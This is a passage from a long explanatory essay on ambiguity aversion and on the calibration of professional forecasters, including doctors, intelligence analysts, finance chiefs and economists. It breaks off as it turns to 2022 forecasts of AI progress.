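The hypothesis also covers comparisons with people who know more. In an ordinary Ellsberg experiment, the experimenter filled the box and therefore knows the proportions, while the participant does not. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* argues that avoiding a bet is sensible when somebody else knows the odds better. When the experimenters removed this imbalance but kept the odds vague, participants preferred the vague bet to the one with known odds. Caution about better-informed people would be reasonable in many real decisions. For example, someone who declines to bet on an unfamiliar share may suspect that the seller knows more about it.

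*Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* proposes a rival account, in which gambling draws attention to unanswered questions. In this model, people avoid a bet when those questions are unpleasant to think about and may seek it out when they are pleasant. A football fan might enjoy wondering who will win on Saturday, but few people enjoy wondering how many red balls are in a box. The model can explain both the liking for familiar subjects and the effect of comparison without any role for credit or blame.

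### Separating skill from vague odds

Unlike a lottery, a bet on one's own answer depends on the person's ability and has vague odds. Heath and Tversky's participants usually had to take both features or neither, so their choices could mean that they liked betting on skill more than they disliked vague odds. Klein and colleagues ran three experiments to separate these features.

They first made the chance of winning a quiz uncertain for a reason unrelated to ability. They asked 47 students to imagine trying to win $100, either in a computer draw with a 70% chance of winning or by answering ten pop culture questions without a mistake. The quiz would use one of two sets of questions, and players would not know in advance which. Half of students at their university could answer every question in one set, and 90% could in the other, so the average chance of winning was also 70%. Similar students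 had rated their knowledge of pop culture as above average, yet 33 of the 47 chose the computer draw.

This suggests that feeling knowledgeable does not make every vague bet attractive. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group with a quiz of fixed difficulty. Some students may have disliked the quiz itself or doubted that they would get all ten answers right.

The next experiment used real prizes and gave people feedback on their ability. After taking ten short tests on subjects such as geography and music, 153 students received false scores that ranged from 20% to 100% and averaged 60%. They didn't know which score belonged to which test. Each then chose one of three games with a $5 prize:

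- In the chance game, the odds of winning were somewhere between about 48% and 74%, depending on a number the computer picked.
- In the balanced quiz, the computer drew one question from each test, and players needed six correct answers out of ten.
- In the random quiz, players also needed six correct answers, but many of the questions might come from their worst test or their best one.

The balanced quiz drew 89 choices, the random quiz 40 and the chance game 24. So most people preferred to rely on skill, even though the chance game was vague too, and most of those who did chose the less vague quiz.

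The two quizzes offered similar odds. If the computer picks the test for each question at random, a player who gets 60% right on average has a 60% chance on every question, and a 63% chance of getting at least six right out of ten. The chance game averaged about 60%. But the experimenters told the students that their chances in the balanced quiz were high, and that their chances in the random quiz were between their lowest and highest scores, 20% and 100%. Students who believed this could have chosen the balanced quiz because they thought they were more likely to win it. Heath and Tversky's matched lotteries avoid this problem.

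The students also chose a game for another person who had supposedly received the same scores. For that person, 56% chose the balanced quiz, 22% the random quiz and 23% the chance game, close to their choices for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose skill mainly to earn credit or feel in control, since somebody else would be playing. It is not decisive, because the same students made both choices and may have wanted to be consistent.

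For the last experiment, 250 students looked for spelling mistakes and then chose a game with a $10 prize. Of these, 93 chose a chance game and 157 chose one of two spelling games. Klein and colleagues count this as a preference for skill, but it is weak evidence. If everyone had picked one of the three games at random, about 167 would have chosen a spelling game. The spelling games also involved a lot of luck. They had ten rounds, and in each round there was a 10% chance that the player would have to take another spelling test and beat an opponent's average. If a is the chance of beating the opponent, the chance of winning the game is

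[1 − 0.1 × (1 − a)]¹⁰

which is about 69% when a is 0.64. A player had a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of winning without having to spell anything.

The students' choice of opponent gave a clearer result. In one spelling game, the opponent's score was the previous participant's average, and the players knew nothing about that person. In the other, it was the average of all previous participants, which is more predictable. Of the 157 students who chose a spelling game, 109 chose to play against the group average. Klein and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity aversion in a choice between two games of skill.

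This preference can be explained without a dislike of vagueness, because students who believe they are above average should prefer competing against the group average to competing against a randomly chosen student. Suppose students' typical scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one student typically scores 5 points above average. If that student's score on a single test also has a standard deviation of 10, the student has a 69% chance of beating the group average but only a 64% chance of beating a randomly chosen student, who might be very good. Many of the students who chose spelling games may have believed they were above average, since they tended to expect higher scores.

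Klein and colleagues also point out that this link between expected scores and choices fits poorly with Heath and Tversky's claim that people favour their own judgement whatever probability they give it. People may choose skill partly because they think they will win.

### The fear of being judged

*Psychological Sources of Ambiguity Avoidance*, by Curley, Yates and Abrams, offers some support for Heath and Tversky's explanation in terms of blame, and later experiments have tested that explanation directly.

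Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008), in *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, began with a small version of the earlier study. They offered 41 students a hypothetical choice between a 50% chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16 on a draw from a box. One group first wrote down their names and email addresses, because someone from the economics department might ask them to explain their choice. In that group, 15 of 19 students chose the known odds, compared with 11 of 22 who gave no personal details. The difference is large, but with so few students it is only just significant in a one-sided test.

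In most experiments of this kind, everyone knows which outcome the participant wants, because people prefer more money to less. To hide this preference, Trautmann and colleagues used two DVDs as prizes, *About a Boy* and *Catch Me if You Can*. They chose these films because most students strongly preferred one, but others could not easily guess which. Each of the 140 participants was certain to win one of the DVDs. If participants kept their preference to themselves, nobody else could tell whether they got the one they wanted.

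The participants drew a card from one of two stacks and rolled a die. Every card assigned an X or an O to each face of the die. Cards in the clear stack had three of each, and cards in the vague stack had an unknown number of each. Participants decided which symbol stood for which DVD, so the experimenters couldn't bias the cards against them. Some participants named their preferred film before choosing a stack, and the rest kept it private. For some participants, the vague stack was 50 cents cheaper.

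| | Chose the clear stack, same price | Chose the clear stack, vague stack 50 cents cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference announced | 65% | 43% |
| Preference private | 33% | 17% |

Keeping the preference private reduced the share choosing the clear stack by about 31 percentage points overall, compared with 20 points for the discount. The discount was not trivial, since participants valued their favourite film only about €2.19 more than the other one.

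This is the best evidence that blame contributes to ambiguity aversion, because the odds and the prizes were the same whether or not people announced their preference. The difference is hard to explain by attention to missing information alone, since the same information was missing in both cases. In a separate experiment with money and Ellsberg's boxes, Trautmann and colleagues also found that people who were more afraid of others' disapproval avoided the unknown box more.

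But blame cannot explain the whole result. If people avoided the vague stack only because others might judge them, those with private preferences should have been indifferent and split about evenly. Instead, two thirds of them chose the vague stack at equal prices. They may have found it more interesting, or privacy may have made it easier to be satisfied with either film. Afterwards, 26 of the 40 people who had chosen the vague stack and had a preference said they had won the film they preferred. This is more than expected by chance, so some may have adjusted their preference to the result.

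A larger replication of Curley, Yates and Abrams suggests that ambiguity avoidance has several causes. In June 2022 Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews research plans before the data exist, provisionally approved the plan. The service's summary, *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022), lists the original study's rival explanations, which include expecting the vague option to be biased against you and expecting to judge your own decision harshly later. Yiu's master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986* (2022), reports the results from 804 participants, after exclusions, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

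Yiu again found that people avoided ambiguity, though the effect was modest. People who avoided ordinary risks also tended to avoid vague ones, with a correlation of 0.38. Yiu found support for evaluation by others as a reason for avoiding ambiguity, but equally strong support for expected regret (standardised effects of 1.41 and 1.43). Yiu also found support for a third reason, the suspicion that the vague option was biased.

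These effects do not show how much each cause influenced people's choices. According to *Reply to decision letter reviews*, a document from the review of the plan, the researchers intended to ask people to rate, from 0 to 6, how justifiable a choice would be to others. People may find a vague bet harder to justify but avoid it for another reason. The instructions for testing suspicion also told people that the unknown bag was likely to be biased against them. One reviewer objected that this gives people information about the odds, which would make avoiding the bag sensible.

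These experiments all concern vague lotteries, which nobody can know much about. They support Heath and Tversky's claim that people fear blame for a bad result, but provide little evidence about the credit that an expert is supposed to enjoy after a correct prediction. To test that, researchers could let football fans bet on their predictions without anyone else learning whether they were right, although the fans would still know and might give themselves credit.

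### Measuring belief and preference separately

Economists have tried to separate how likely people think an event is from how much they like betting on it, without relying on stated probabilities. Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, a project that began as joint work with Tversky, sets out the basis for one method. Suppose a bet pays a prize x if event A happens, and a lottery pays the same prize with a known probability p. Their values are

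bet on A = W(A) × v(x)

lottery = w(p) × v(x)

Here v(x) is the value of the prize to the person, and W and w are the weights the person gives to the event and to the known probability. A weight need not equal a probability. For example, people often treat a small chance as if it were larger, even when they know the exact odds.

The researcher adjusts p until the person has no preference between the two bets. This value of p is the matching probability. The prize is the same in both bets, so v(x) cancels out, leaving W(A) = w(p). A general dislike of risk lowers the value of both bets but leaves the matching probability unchanged.

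The matching probability still combines belief with any liking for the subject. In Ellsberg's problem, someone might match a bet on red from the unknown box with a 45% lottery and do the same for green. The two add up to 90%, but the probabilities of red and green must add up to 100%. Wakker therefore suggests passing a person's belief through a second function that reflects how they feel about the source of uncertainty, such as a particular box or sport.

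Asking people to value bets both for and against an event helps address the sceptic's objection to Heath and Tversky, that people who say 70% but prefer their own prediction to a 70% lottery may privately believe the chance is higher. Suppose two football fans both say that their team has a 70% chance of winning, and both value a bet on the team as much as a 76% lottery. How they value the opposite bet, that the team will not win, can show why. A fan who really believes 76% should value it as much as a 24% lottery. A fan who believes 70%, but values any bet on football as if its chance of winning were six points higher, should value it as much as a 36% lottery.

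If m is the matching probability for an event and n is the one for its opposite, and the liking for the subject adds equally to both, then

belief = (1 + m − n)/2

This gives 76% for the fan with the higher belief and 70% for the fan who likes football bets. Comparing these figures with how often the team wins would show whether either fan is overconfident.

People also respond less to differences in likelihood when the odds are unknown, and tend to give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones. Suppose the second fan's matching probability rises by only 8 points for every 10-point rise in belief, and is 72% for the team winning and 40% for it not winning. The formula would then give a belief of 66% instead of the fan's actual 70%, and one pair of bets would not reveal the error.

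Abdellaoui, Baillon, Placido and Wakker (2011) estimated a curve, called a source function, for each source of uncertainty. The curve converts a person's probabilities into willingness to bet. Its height shows how much the person likes betting on that source, and its slope shows how well they distinguish levels of likelihood. Researchers can also infer the probabilities from the person's choices, by finding events they are equally willing to bet on and treating those events as equally likely.

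Weak sensitivity to likelihood would produce the pattern that the regression hypothesis predicted for Heath and Tversky's quiz. The students showed the opposite pattern, so weak sensitivity may even have made the competence effect look smaller than it was.

This evidence mostly concerns gains. Wakker reports an experiment by Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber in which people were about as sensitive to likelihood for losses as for gains, but gave uncertain events more weight when facing losses. An expert who likes to bet on a subject to win money may therefore behave differently when a mistake would bring a loss.

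Source functions measure the size of a preference but do not explain it. Wakker notes that a preference for one source may mostly reflect suspicion of an opponent or a feeling of competence, both of which can change with the situation. The bets also do not show whether people's underlying beliefs obey the rules of probability. If someone's subjective likelihoods for an event and its opposite add up to more than 100%, the method will count the excess as a liking for the bet.

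The precision of people's beliefs may also affect their choices. *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk* reports two experiments in which participants learned about options by sampling their outcomes. Those whose beliefs seemed more spread out were more likely to avoid the ambiguous options, and a model that separated beliefs from preferences fitted best. The results suggest that people often avoid an option because they have only a rough idea of its odds, which is different from disliking uncertainty itself. A feeling of competence may work partly by making the odds seem less vague.

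### Investors who feel competent

Heath and Tversky suggested that a liking for the familiar might affect how people invest. Graham, Huang and Harvey tested this with survey data in *Investor Competence, Trading Frequency, and Home Bias* (2009). Investors who felt competent traded more often and held more foreign investments. Men and more educated investors were more likely to feel competent.

More frequent trading fits the idea that people like acting on their own judgement when they feel knowledgeable. The result for foreign investments is harder to interpret. Feeling competent about familiar companies would seem to favour domestic shares, but feeling competent about investing in general may make foreign markets less intimidating. The competence hypothesis could accommodate either result, so this is not a demanding test of it.

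The causation could also run the other way, since frequent trading may make people feel more competent. Wealth could contribute to both, because richer people can afford more advice and have more money to spread across countries. Researchers can adjust for income and education, but not for every difference between confident and hesitant investors.

Graham and colleagues consider overconfidence an unlikely explanation for their results, but it is difficult to rule out with survey correlations alone, because investors who feel competent may also expect higher returns than they will get. They also found that optimism about the home market was separately related to how much people invested abroad, so beliefs about returns seem to play some part.

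## The forecasting records of working professionals

People may make errors in psychologists' quizzes and bets that they avoid in their own jobs, so researchers have also scored forecasts that professionals made in or about their own field. Weather forecasters were well calibrated, but chief financial officers gave ranges that contained the true value less than half as often as they should have.

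The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain to the public nationwide since 1965 (*Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*, 1984). Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from everyday forecasts and experiments in the United States that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. In meteorology, "reliable" means well-calibrated.

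The temperature result is more impressive, because people usually do much worse with ranges than with yes-or-no questions. In the experiment in Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), forecasters gave a range of temperatures and the probability that the actual temperature would fall inside it.

Physicians did less well. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients who might have it. Their judgements did reflect how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was, and they seemed to use the disease's prevalence correctly. Their probabilities therefore distinguished sicker patients from healthier ones, and a simple correction can repair this kind of overestimation.

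A larger and more recent study suggests that such overestimates are common. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) reports on a survey sent to 723 practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states, of whom 585 responded. The respondents read short patient descriptions and estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* gives some of the answers from attending physicians, who are fully trained. The estimates from residents and nurse practitioners were further from the evidence.

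| Condition and test result | Attending physicians' estimate | Estimate from scientific evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, positive X-ray | 95% | 46% to 65% |
| Pneumonia, negative X-ray | 50% | 10% to 19% |
| Breast cancer, positive mammogram | 50% | 3% to 9% |

The physicians seem to have started from much too high a probability of pneumonia and also read too much into a positive X-ray. A given test result multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed amount, so if a doctor's only error were too high a starting probability, the odds would be too high by the same factor after either result. The physicians' odds were 19 to 1 after a positive X-ray, which is 10 to 22 times too high, and 1 to 1 after a negative one, which is 4 to 9 times too high. This calculation is rough because it treats the typical answers as if they came from one doctor.

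These doctors judged imaginary patients, and the correct answers came from published research. The limbic, a medical news service, reported two other possible explanations. Many respondents worked in places where disease is more common than in the research, and some may have had a strong wish not to miss anything harmful. That wish is a good reason to order an X-ray for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia, but not to call the chance 50%. If a doctor lets it raise the estimate, a patient or colleague who relies on that estimate can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the wish.

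"Overconfidence" is also an awkward word for this error. A physician who gives a woman with a positive mammogram a 50% chance of cancer is as unsure as possible, although the evidence would justify being 91% to 97% sure that she does not have it. "Overprediction" fits the doctors better. Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002) use that term in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* when a person's probabilities for an event are higher than its actual frequency at every level.

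### Feedback and predictability

Feedback is the obvious explanation for the difference between the records of weather forecasters and doctors. Forecasters make hundreds of forecasts a year and learn within a day or so whether it rained. A doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient who recovered at home.

Koehler and colleagues examine another explanation, from laboratory research on how people judge probabilities. People may focus on how well a case fits their picture of the event, and neglect both how common the event is and how informative their evidence is.

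Suppose a set of symptoms is four times as likely in patients with a disease as in patients without it. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, someone with these symptoms has an 80% chance of having it. Where only 5% of patients have it, the odds are 4 × 5/95, or a 17% chance. Where 80% have it, the chance is 94%. A doctor who says "80%" in all three clinics is well calibrated in the first, greatly overestimates the chance of disease in the second and underestimates it in the third.

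Weak evidence causes a different error. If the symptoms are only one and a half times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, the chance in the first clinic is 60%. A doctor who still says "80%" because the patient looks like a typical case is overconfident there too. This part of the explanation closely resembles Griffin and Tversky's claim that people pay too little attention to the weight of evidence.

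The two explanations can both be right, because feedback may be how people learn what is common and what is predictable. But they lead to different predictions about professions with good feedback and unpredictable outcomes, or with poor feedback and predictable ones. The pneumonia study alone doesn't settle the matter. The physicians overestimated the probability of an uncommon disease, as they would if they neglected its rarity, yet Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead thought that they used information about its rarity correctly. The weather forecasters' record is not a pure test of feedback either, because by the 1980s the National Weather Service was also producing probabilities by statistical methods, and a forecaster who starts with a calibrated number has less opportunity to go wrong.

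### Intelligence analysts and political experts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their calibration was good. Their main fault was underconfidence. They expressed more doubt than their accuracy justified, which makes intelligence less useful to the people who act on it. The good calibration is contrary to what the feedback explanation implies, because intelligence analysts get little of the quick, clear feedback that weather forecasters get.

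Friedman's national security officials were badly overconfident, but they were often answering questions outside their specialty. The Canadian analysts had time to study their questions and could largely choose what to forecast, which probably led them to pick events they could predict.

The predictability explanation accounts for the analysts' underconfidence, since people who neglect how good their evidence is will be too cautious when it is very good. But it does not fit the finding that the analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts than on easier ones, which is the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. They were also more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policy. Fear of blame might explain that, because a confident mistake on an important question would be especially embarrassing.

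Philip Tetlock's political experts, who forecast similar subjects, had a much worse record and were overconfident. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people who, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Beware Expert Predictions* (2006), made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He gathered about 28,000 forecasts over almost 20 years, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Bold, Confident and WRONG* (2016).

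In the study reported in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts rated three possible outcomes for each question from 0 to 10, and the three ratings added up to 10. A question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

With this design, the experts' probabilities could not be too high on average. Each set of three added up to 100% and exactly one of the three outcomes happened, so the average probability and the average frequency were both one third. The experts could only be overconfident by giving ratings that were too extreme, too close to 10 for the outcomes they expected and too close to 0 for the others.

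The questions may also help explain why these experts did worse than the Canadian analysts. If the growth example is typical, Tetlock divided the possibilities into three outcomes that were all plausible. An analyst writing a report can make easier predictions, such as that a stable government will survive the year. A fair comparison would need both groups to answer the same questions.

The Journal of Accountancy also reports that the more specialised forecasters were less accurate. This finding would fit Griffin and Tversky's suggestion that experts can build persuasive stories about barely predictable events. But specialists might also make bolder predictions or take on harder questions, so the result does not show that studying a country makes people worse at forecasting it.

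### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Every quarter, researchers at Duke University asked the chief financial officers of American companies for a low and a high figure for the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. The officers were supposed to see a 10% chance of a return below the low figure and a 10% chance of one above the high figure, so the range between them should have contained the return 80% of the time.

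Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey examined more than 13,300 of these forecasts from ten years of surveys, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2013). In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), they found that the ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

The finance chiefs' 80% ranges were a little over a third as wide as they should have been, assuming that returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly. An 80% range has to extend 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre, while a range that contains the return 36% of the time extends only 0.47. Any error in the centres would account for some of the misses, which would mean the ranges were less narrow than this estimate.

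The 13,300 forecasts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because all the finance chiefs were predicting the same index, and forecasts made in successive quarters for the following year cover overlapping periods. Ten years of surveys cover only about ten separate years of returns, including the 2008 crash. A group with sensible ranges could have had a poor hit rate in such a turbulent period.

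Option prices provide a check that does not depend on how the decade turned out. The VIX, an index calculated from these prices, measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move. *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity* (2025) reports that finance chiefs became less confident when their forecasts were more extreme, which partly corrected their overconfidence. Even so, the optimistic ones expected less than half the volatility implied by the VIX. If the true standard deviation is twice what a person assumes, their 80% range will contain the outcome only about 48% of the time, even if it is centred correctly. The VIX tends to be somewhat higher than the volatility that follows, so this comparison slightly exaggerates the error, but an unlucky decade probably does not explain the whole gap.

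Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' prospects, and that their companies invested and borrowed more. These are correlations, and overconfidence may not be the cause, since companies with ambitious plans may prefer to hire confident people.

Overconfidence also appears among professionals whose work is closer to stock forecasting than a finance chief's. *Learning to be overprecise* (2024) uses 20 years of the ZEW Financial Market Survey, which collects forecasts from German financial professionals. The more than 40,000 forecast ranges in the survey were too narrow throughout the period, and the group as a whole showed no sign of learning.

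The individual forecasters widened their ranges after a miss and narrowed them after a hit, but not by enough to become well calibrated. The researchers found that self-attribution bias fitted the data better than a purely rational model of learning did. People with this bias credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck, so they learn too much from hits and too little from misses. Heath and Tversky used a similar idea to explain why people enjoy betting on their own judgement, but here the bias would distort the forecasters' probability judgements.

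Slow feedback may still contribute to overconfidence. Suppose an executive's 80% ranges contain the truth 36% of the time. In ten separate forecasts, the executive can expect three or four hits, while someone whose 80% ranges were accurate would have less than a 1% chance of four or fewer. Ten results are therefore enough to notice the problem. A weather forecaster can collect that many in a fortnight, but an executive who makes one forecast a year needs a decade.

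### The US Survey of Professional Forecasters

Economists have a longer public record than any of these groups except the weather forecasters. The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. About 40 forecasters take part each quarter. They give single predictions and also probabilities for a set of ranges, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. In May 2024, for example, they gave an average probability of 40% to inflation, excluding food and energy, being between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

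Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed these probabilities in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). According to Gaskell, writing on a management blog, they used 16,559 forecasts and looked at the range each forecaster thought most likely. On average the forecasters were 53% confident in that range but right 23% of the time. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) adds that when forecasters were 100% confident, they were right only about two thirds of the time.

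The forecasters were not systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic about the economy. More experienced forecasters were right more often but were also more confident, so experience did not eliminate their overconfidence, much as McKenzie and colleagues found with their experts. To guard against chance findings, Campbell and Moore explored one half of the data, checked the results on the other half, and gave priority to those that appeared in both, as *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal* (2024) reports.

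Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, reached a more mixed verdict in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), which presents research with Federico Bassetti and Roberto Casarin. They fitted a flexible curve to each forecaster's probabilities for output growth and inflation between 1982 and 2022. The variance of this curve measures how uncertain the forecaster claimed to be. They then calculated the average of

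(actual outcome − forecast)² / stated variance

If forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, this ratio should average 1. A higher figure means that they were overconfident.

For forecasts made one to two years ahead, the ratio was between 2 and 4 for both growth and inflation. On a bell curve, a forecaster's 80% ranges would contain the outcome about 64% of the time with a ratio of 2, and about 48% with a ratio of 4. For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the average ratio was below 1, so the forecasters were too cautious.

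The long-range estimates are imprecise. For growth, the ratio was clearly above 1 only for forecasts made more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the 90% margins of error included 1 at every horizon, so the data are compatible with no overconfidence about inflation. A few large errors can also dominate an average of squares. If a forecaster has a ratio of 1 in nine years out of ten and misses a recession in the other year by five times the stated standard deviation, the ratio for that year is 25 and the average over the decade is 3.4. The general pattern holds without the COVID-19 period, but the amount of long-range overconfidence varies with the years included, especially for inflation.

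### Why the two analyses differ

Campbell and Moore's main figures combine forecasts made at different times before the outcome, so they cannot show that people are too cautious close to the event. The two analyses also penalise errors differently. If a forecaster gives 60% to growth of 2.0% to 2.9% and growth turns out to be 1.9%, Campbell and Moore count a miss, while Del Negro and his co-authors record a very small squared error. A forecast that misses a deep recession counts as one miss in the first analysis but can dominate the average squared error in the second.

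Random error in the stated probabilities could also make forecasters look worse on the first measure. Campbell and Moore used the range to which each forecaster gave the highest probability. If a forecaster's probabilities contain random error, the highest one is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the quiz answers people feel surest about tend to be right less often than they expect.

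These differences do not seem large enough to reconcile the results. Each survey asks about the current year and the next, so roughly three eighths of the forecasts are made in the last three quarters of the year they concern. Del Negro found forecasters too cautious in that period, so the ranges they thought most likely should have been right at least 53% of the time. Those forecasts alone would contribute 20 percentage points to the overall hit rate. For the overall rate to be 23%, the other forecasts would have to be right only about 5% of the time, which is hard to believe when professionals are choosing the range they think most likely.

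Differences in the data may explain more. Campbell and Moore's forecasts go back to 1968 and include unemployment. Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, points out that until 1981 the survey's output question concerned growth before adjustment for inflation, and that some of the early inflation questions did not refer to the usual years. Statisticians also revise growth figures after publication, so a forecaster's range can be right for the first estimate and wrong for a later one. The 53% and 23% are therefore less reliable measures of the size of the overconfidence than they appear. Del Negro's results are more informative about when it occurs, and Clements found much the same pattern with a different method.

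Using surveys from 1981 to 2010, Clements found that forecasters in the fourth quarter of a year behaved as if they could predict that year's growth only to within about one percentage point, when their actual errors justified a margin of half a point. For inflation at the same stage, their stated uncertainty was about two and a half times what their errors justified.

Clements also shows how quickly uncertainty ought to shrink. Growth from one year to the next is roughly a weighted sum of quarterly growth rates. The weights rise from 1/4 in the second quarter of the earlier year to 1 in the first quarter of the target year, then fall back to 1/4 in the last quarter. If quarterly growth rates are unrelated to each other, the remaining variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights for the quarters that are still unknown. Compared with a forecast made at the start of the earlier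 year, the standard deviation should be:

| When the forecast is made | Remaining uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| First quarter of the target year | 83% |
| Second quarter | 56% |
| Third quarter | 34% |
| Fourth quarter | 15% |

Most of the year's growth is already determined by autumn. The forecasters' stated uncertainty fell as the year went on, but by less than their errors did.

This result supports the idea that people neglect predictability, because the forecasters were overconfident when the outcome was hard to predict and underconfident when it was easy. It also avoids a problem in the quiz studies, where researchers measured difficulty and overconfidence from the same answers. The weights come from how statisticians calculate annual growth, so they don't depend on how well the forecasters did.

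Part of the short-range caution could come from the survey form. A forecaster who is almost certain that growth will be very close to 2% may have to split their probability between the ranges on either side, and will then look much less certain than they are. This would not explain why the same people are overconfident a year earlier.

In a companion article, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), Del Negro tested whether forecasters make larger errors when they say they are less certain. If their stated uncertainty were a perfect guide, errors would double when it doubled. For growth forecasts more than five quarters ahead, there was no relationship between the two. For long-range inflation forecasts, errors were only about 15% to 40% larger when stated uncertainty doubled. At three quarters or less, the results for both growth and inflation were consistent with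 errors doubling.

The same was true of differences between forecasters. Some consistently claim to be much more certain than others, but those who claim more certainty about growth in the distant future are no more accurate. Anyone choosing between two long-range forecasts should therefore ignore how confident the forecasters sound. Widening everyone's ranges by a fixed amount would improve their calibration on average, but it would not reveal which years will be turbulent. (Del Negro suggests that disagreement between forecasters' models matters more at long range.)

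### Too much faith in private information

A forecaster's range can be too narrow because they trust one source of information too much. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) argue that forecasters in the US survey put too much trust in what they alone know or believe, such as their own reading of the data.

Researchers usually cannot see what information a forecaster had. Adam and colleagues noticed that the survey form shows the latest official figures next to the answer boxes, so every participant must have seen them. Participants had also predicted those figures in the previous round. The difference between the official figure and a forecaster's earlier prediction was therefore news to that forecaster, and the researchers could calculate its size. They divided each forecast revision into a response to this public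 news, a part that reflected earlier beliefs, and a remainder that they attributed to private information.

The forecasters' errors were predictable from these parts, which means they did not use all their information well. They stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs for every variable and horizon, overreacted to private information for nearly all of them, and underreacted to public news in most cases.

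Overestimating the precision of a private estimate can produce all three errors. Suppose a forecaster has a public and a private estimate of growth, each with an error variance of 1. The best forecast gives each a weight of one half and has an error variance of 0.5. A forecaster who thinks the private estimate has half its actual standard deviation will give it a weight of 4/5. The error variance is then (4/5)² + (1/5)², or 0.68, which is worse than the achievable 0.5, but the forecaster believes it is only 0.2. Squared errors are therefore on average 3.4 times as large as the forecaster expects.

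Adam and colleagues estimate that forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of this noise by a factor of 2 to 5. A factor of 5 would raise the weight on the private estimate in this example to 96%.

Their forecasts extend only about a year ahead, where Del Negro found that forecasters are mostly too cautious. The findings are compatible, because a range must also allow for events that nobody can yet know about. If such events add a variance of 1, and the forecaster in the example allows 1.5 for them, the stated variance is 1.7 and the actual one is 1.68. A range can therefore look well calibrated even though the forecaster is misusing private information, because allowing too much for unknown events offsets that error.

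It is less clear that the forecasters believe their private information is so good. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, also found that forecasters change their predictions too much, and that both overconfidence and strategic behaviour could explain this. For example, a forecaster may publish a bolder number than they believe in order to stand out. Adam and colleagues do not claim to know why forecasters rely so heavily on private information. If the cause is strategic, showing forecasters their past errors would change little, because they would already know their published numbers were too bold.

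Errors that forecasters don't share tend to cancel out in an average. Meyer, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, compared finance chiefs' growth forecasts with those of the professional survey. The finance chiefs disagreed about three times as much as the professionals did and made larger individual errors, but their average forecast was about as accurate. Doubling the number of finance chiefs in the average reduced its error by about 11%. The reduction would have been 29% if their errors had been unrelated, so the finance chiefs shared some errors, which would remain in the average of even a very large group.

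### Pandemics and failed replications

Some professional records cover only a few, closely related outcomes. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave a range for each of four outcomes, meant to have a 75% chance of containing it. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges. Laypeople, including those who were good with numbers, were less accurate and more overconfident.

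All four outcomes belonged to one pandemic, which was more severe by the end of the year than most experts expected, so this result alone could reflect one shared misjudgement. But experts had also given ranges that were too narrow for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which turned out less severe than they predicted. These errors in opposite directions suggest overconfidence rather than a general tendency to underestimate epidemics.

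*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* scored researchers' forecasts of whether five repeated laboratory experiments would confirm the original findings, and none of them did. The average Brier score for predicting whether a repeat would give a statistically significant result was 0.55, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Because no repeat succeeded, giving every study a 74% chance would have produced the same score. Forecasters with identified expertise did slightly worse than the others, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.52. The same forecasts would have scored much better if two or three of the studies had succeeded.

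### Forecasts of AI progress made in 2022

The same caution applies to the forecasts about artificial intelligence from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments such as the Good Judgment Project's. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

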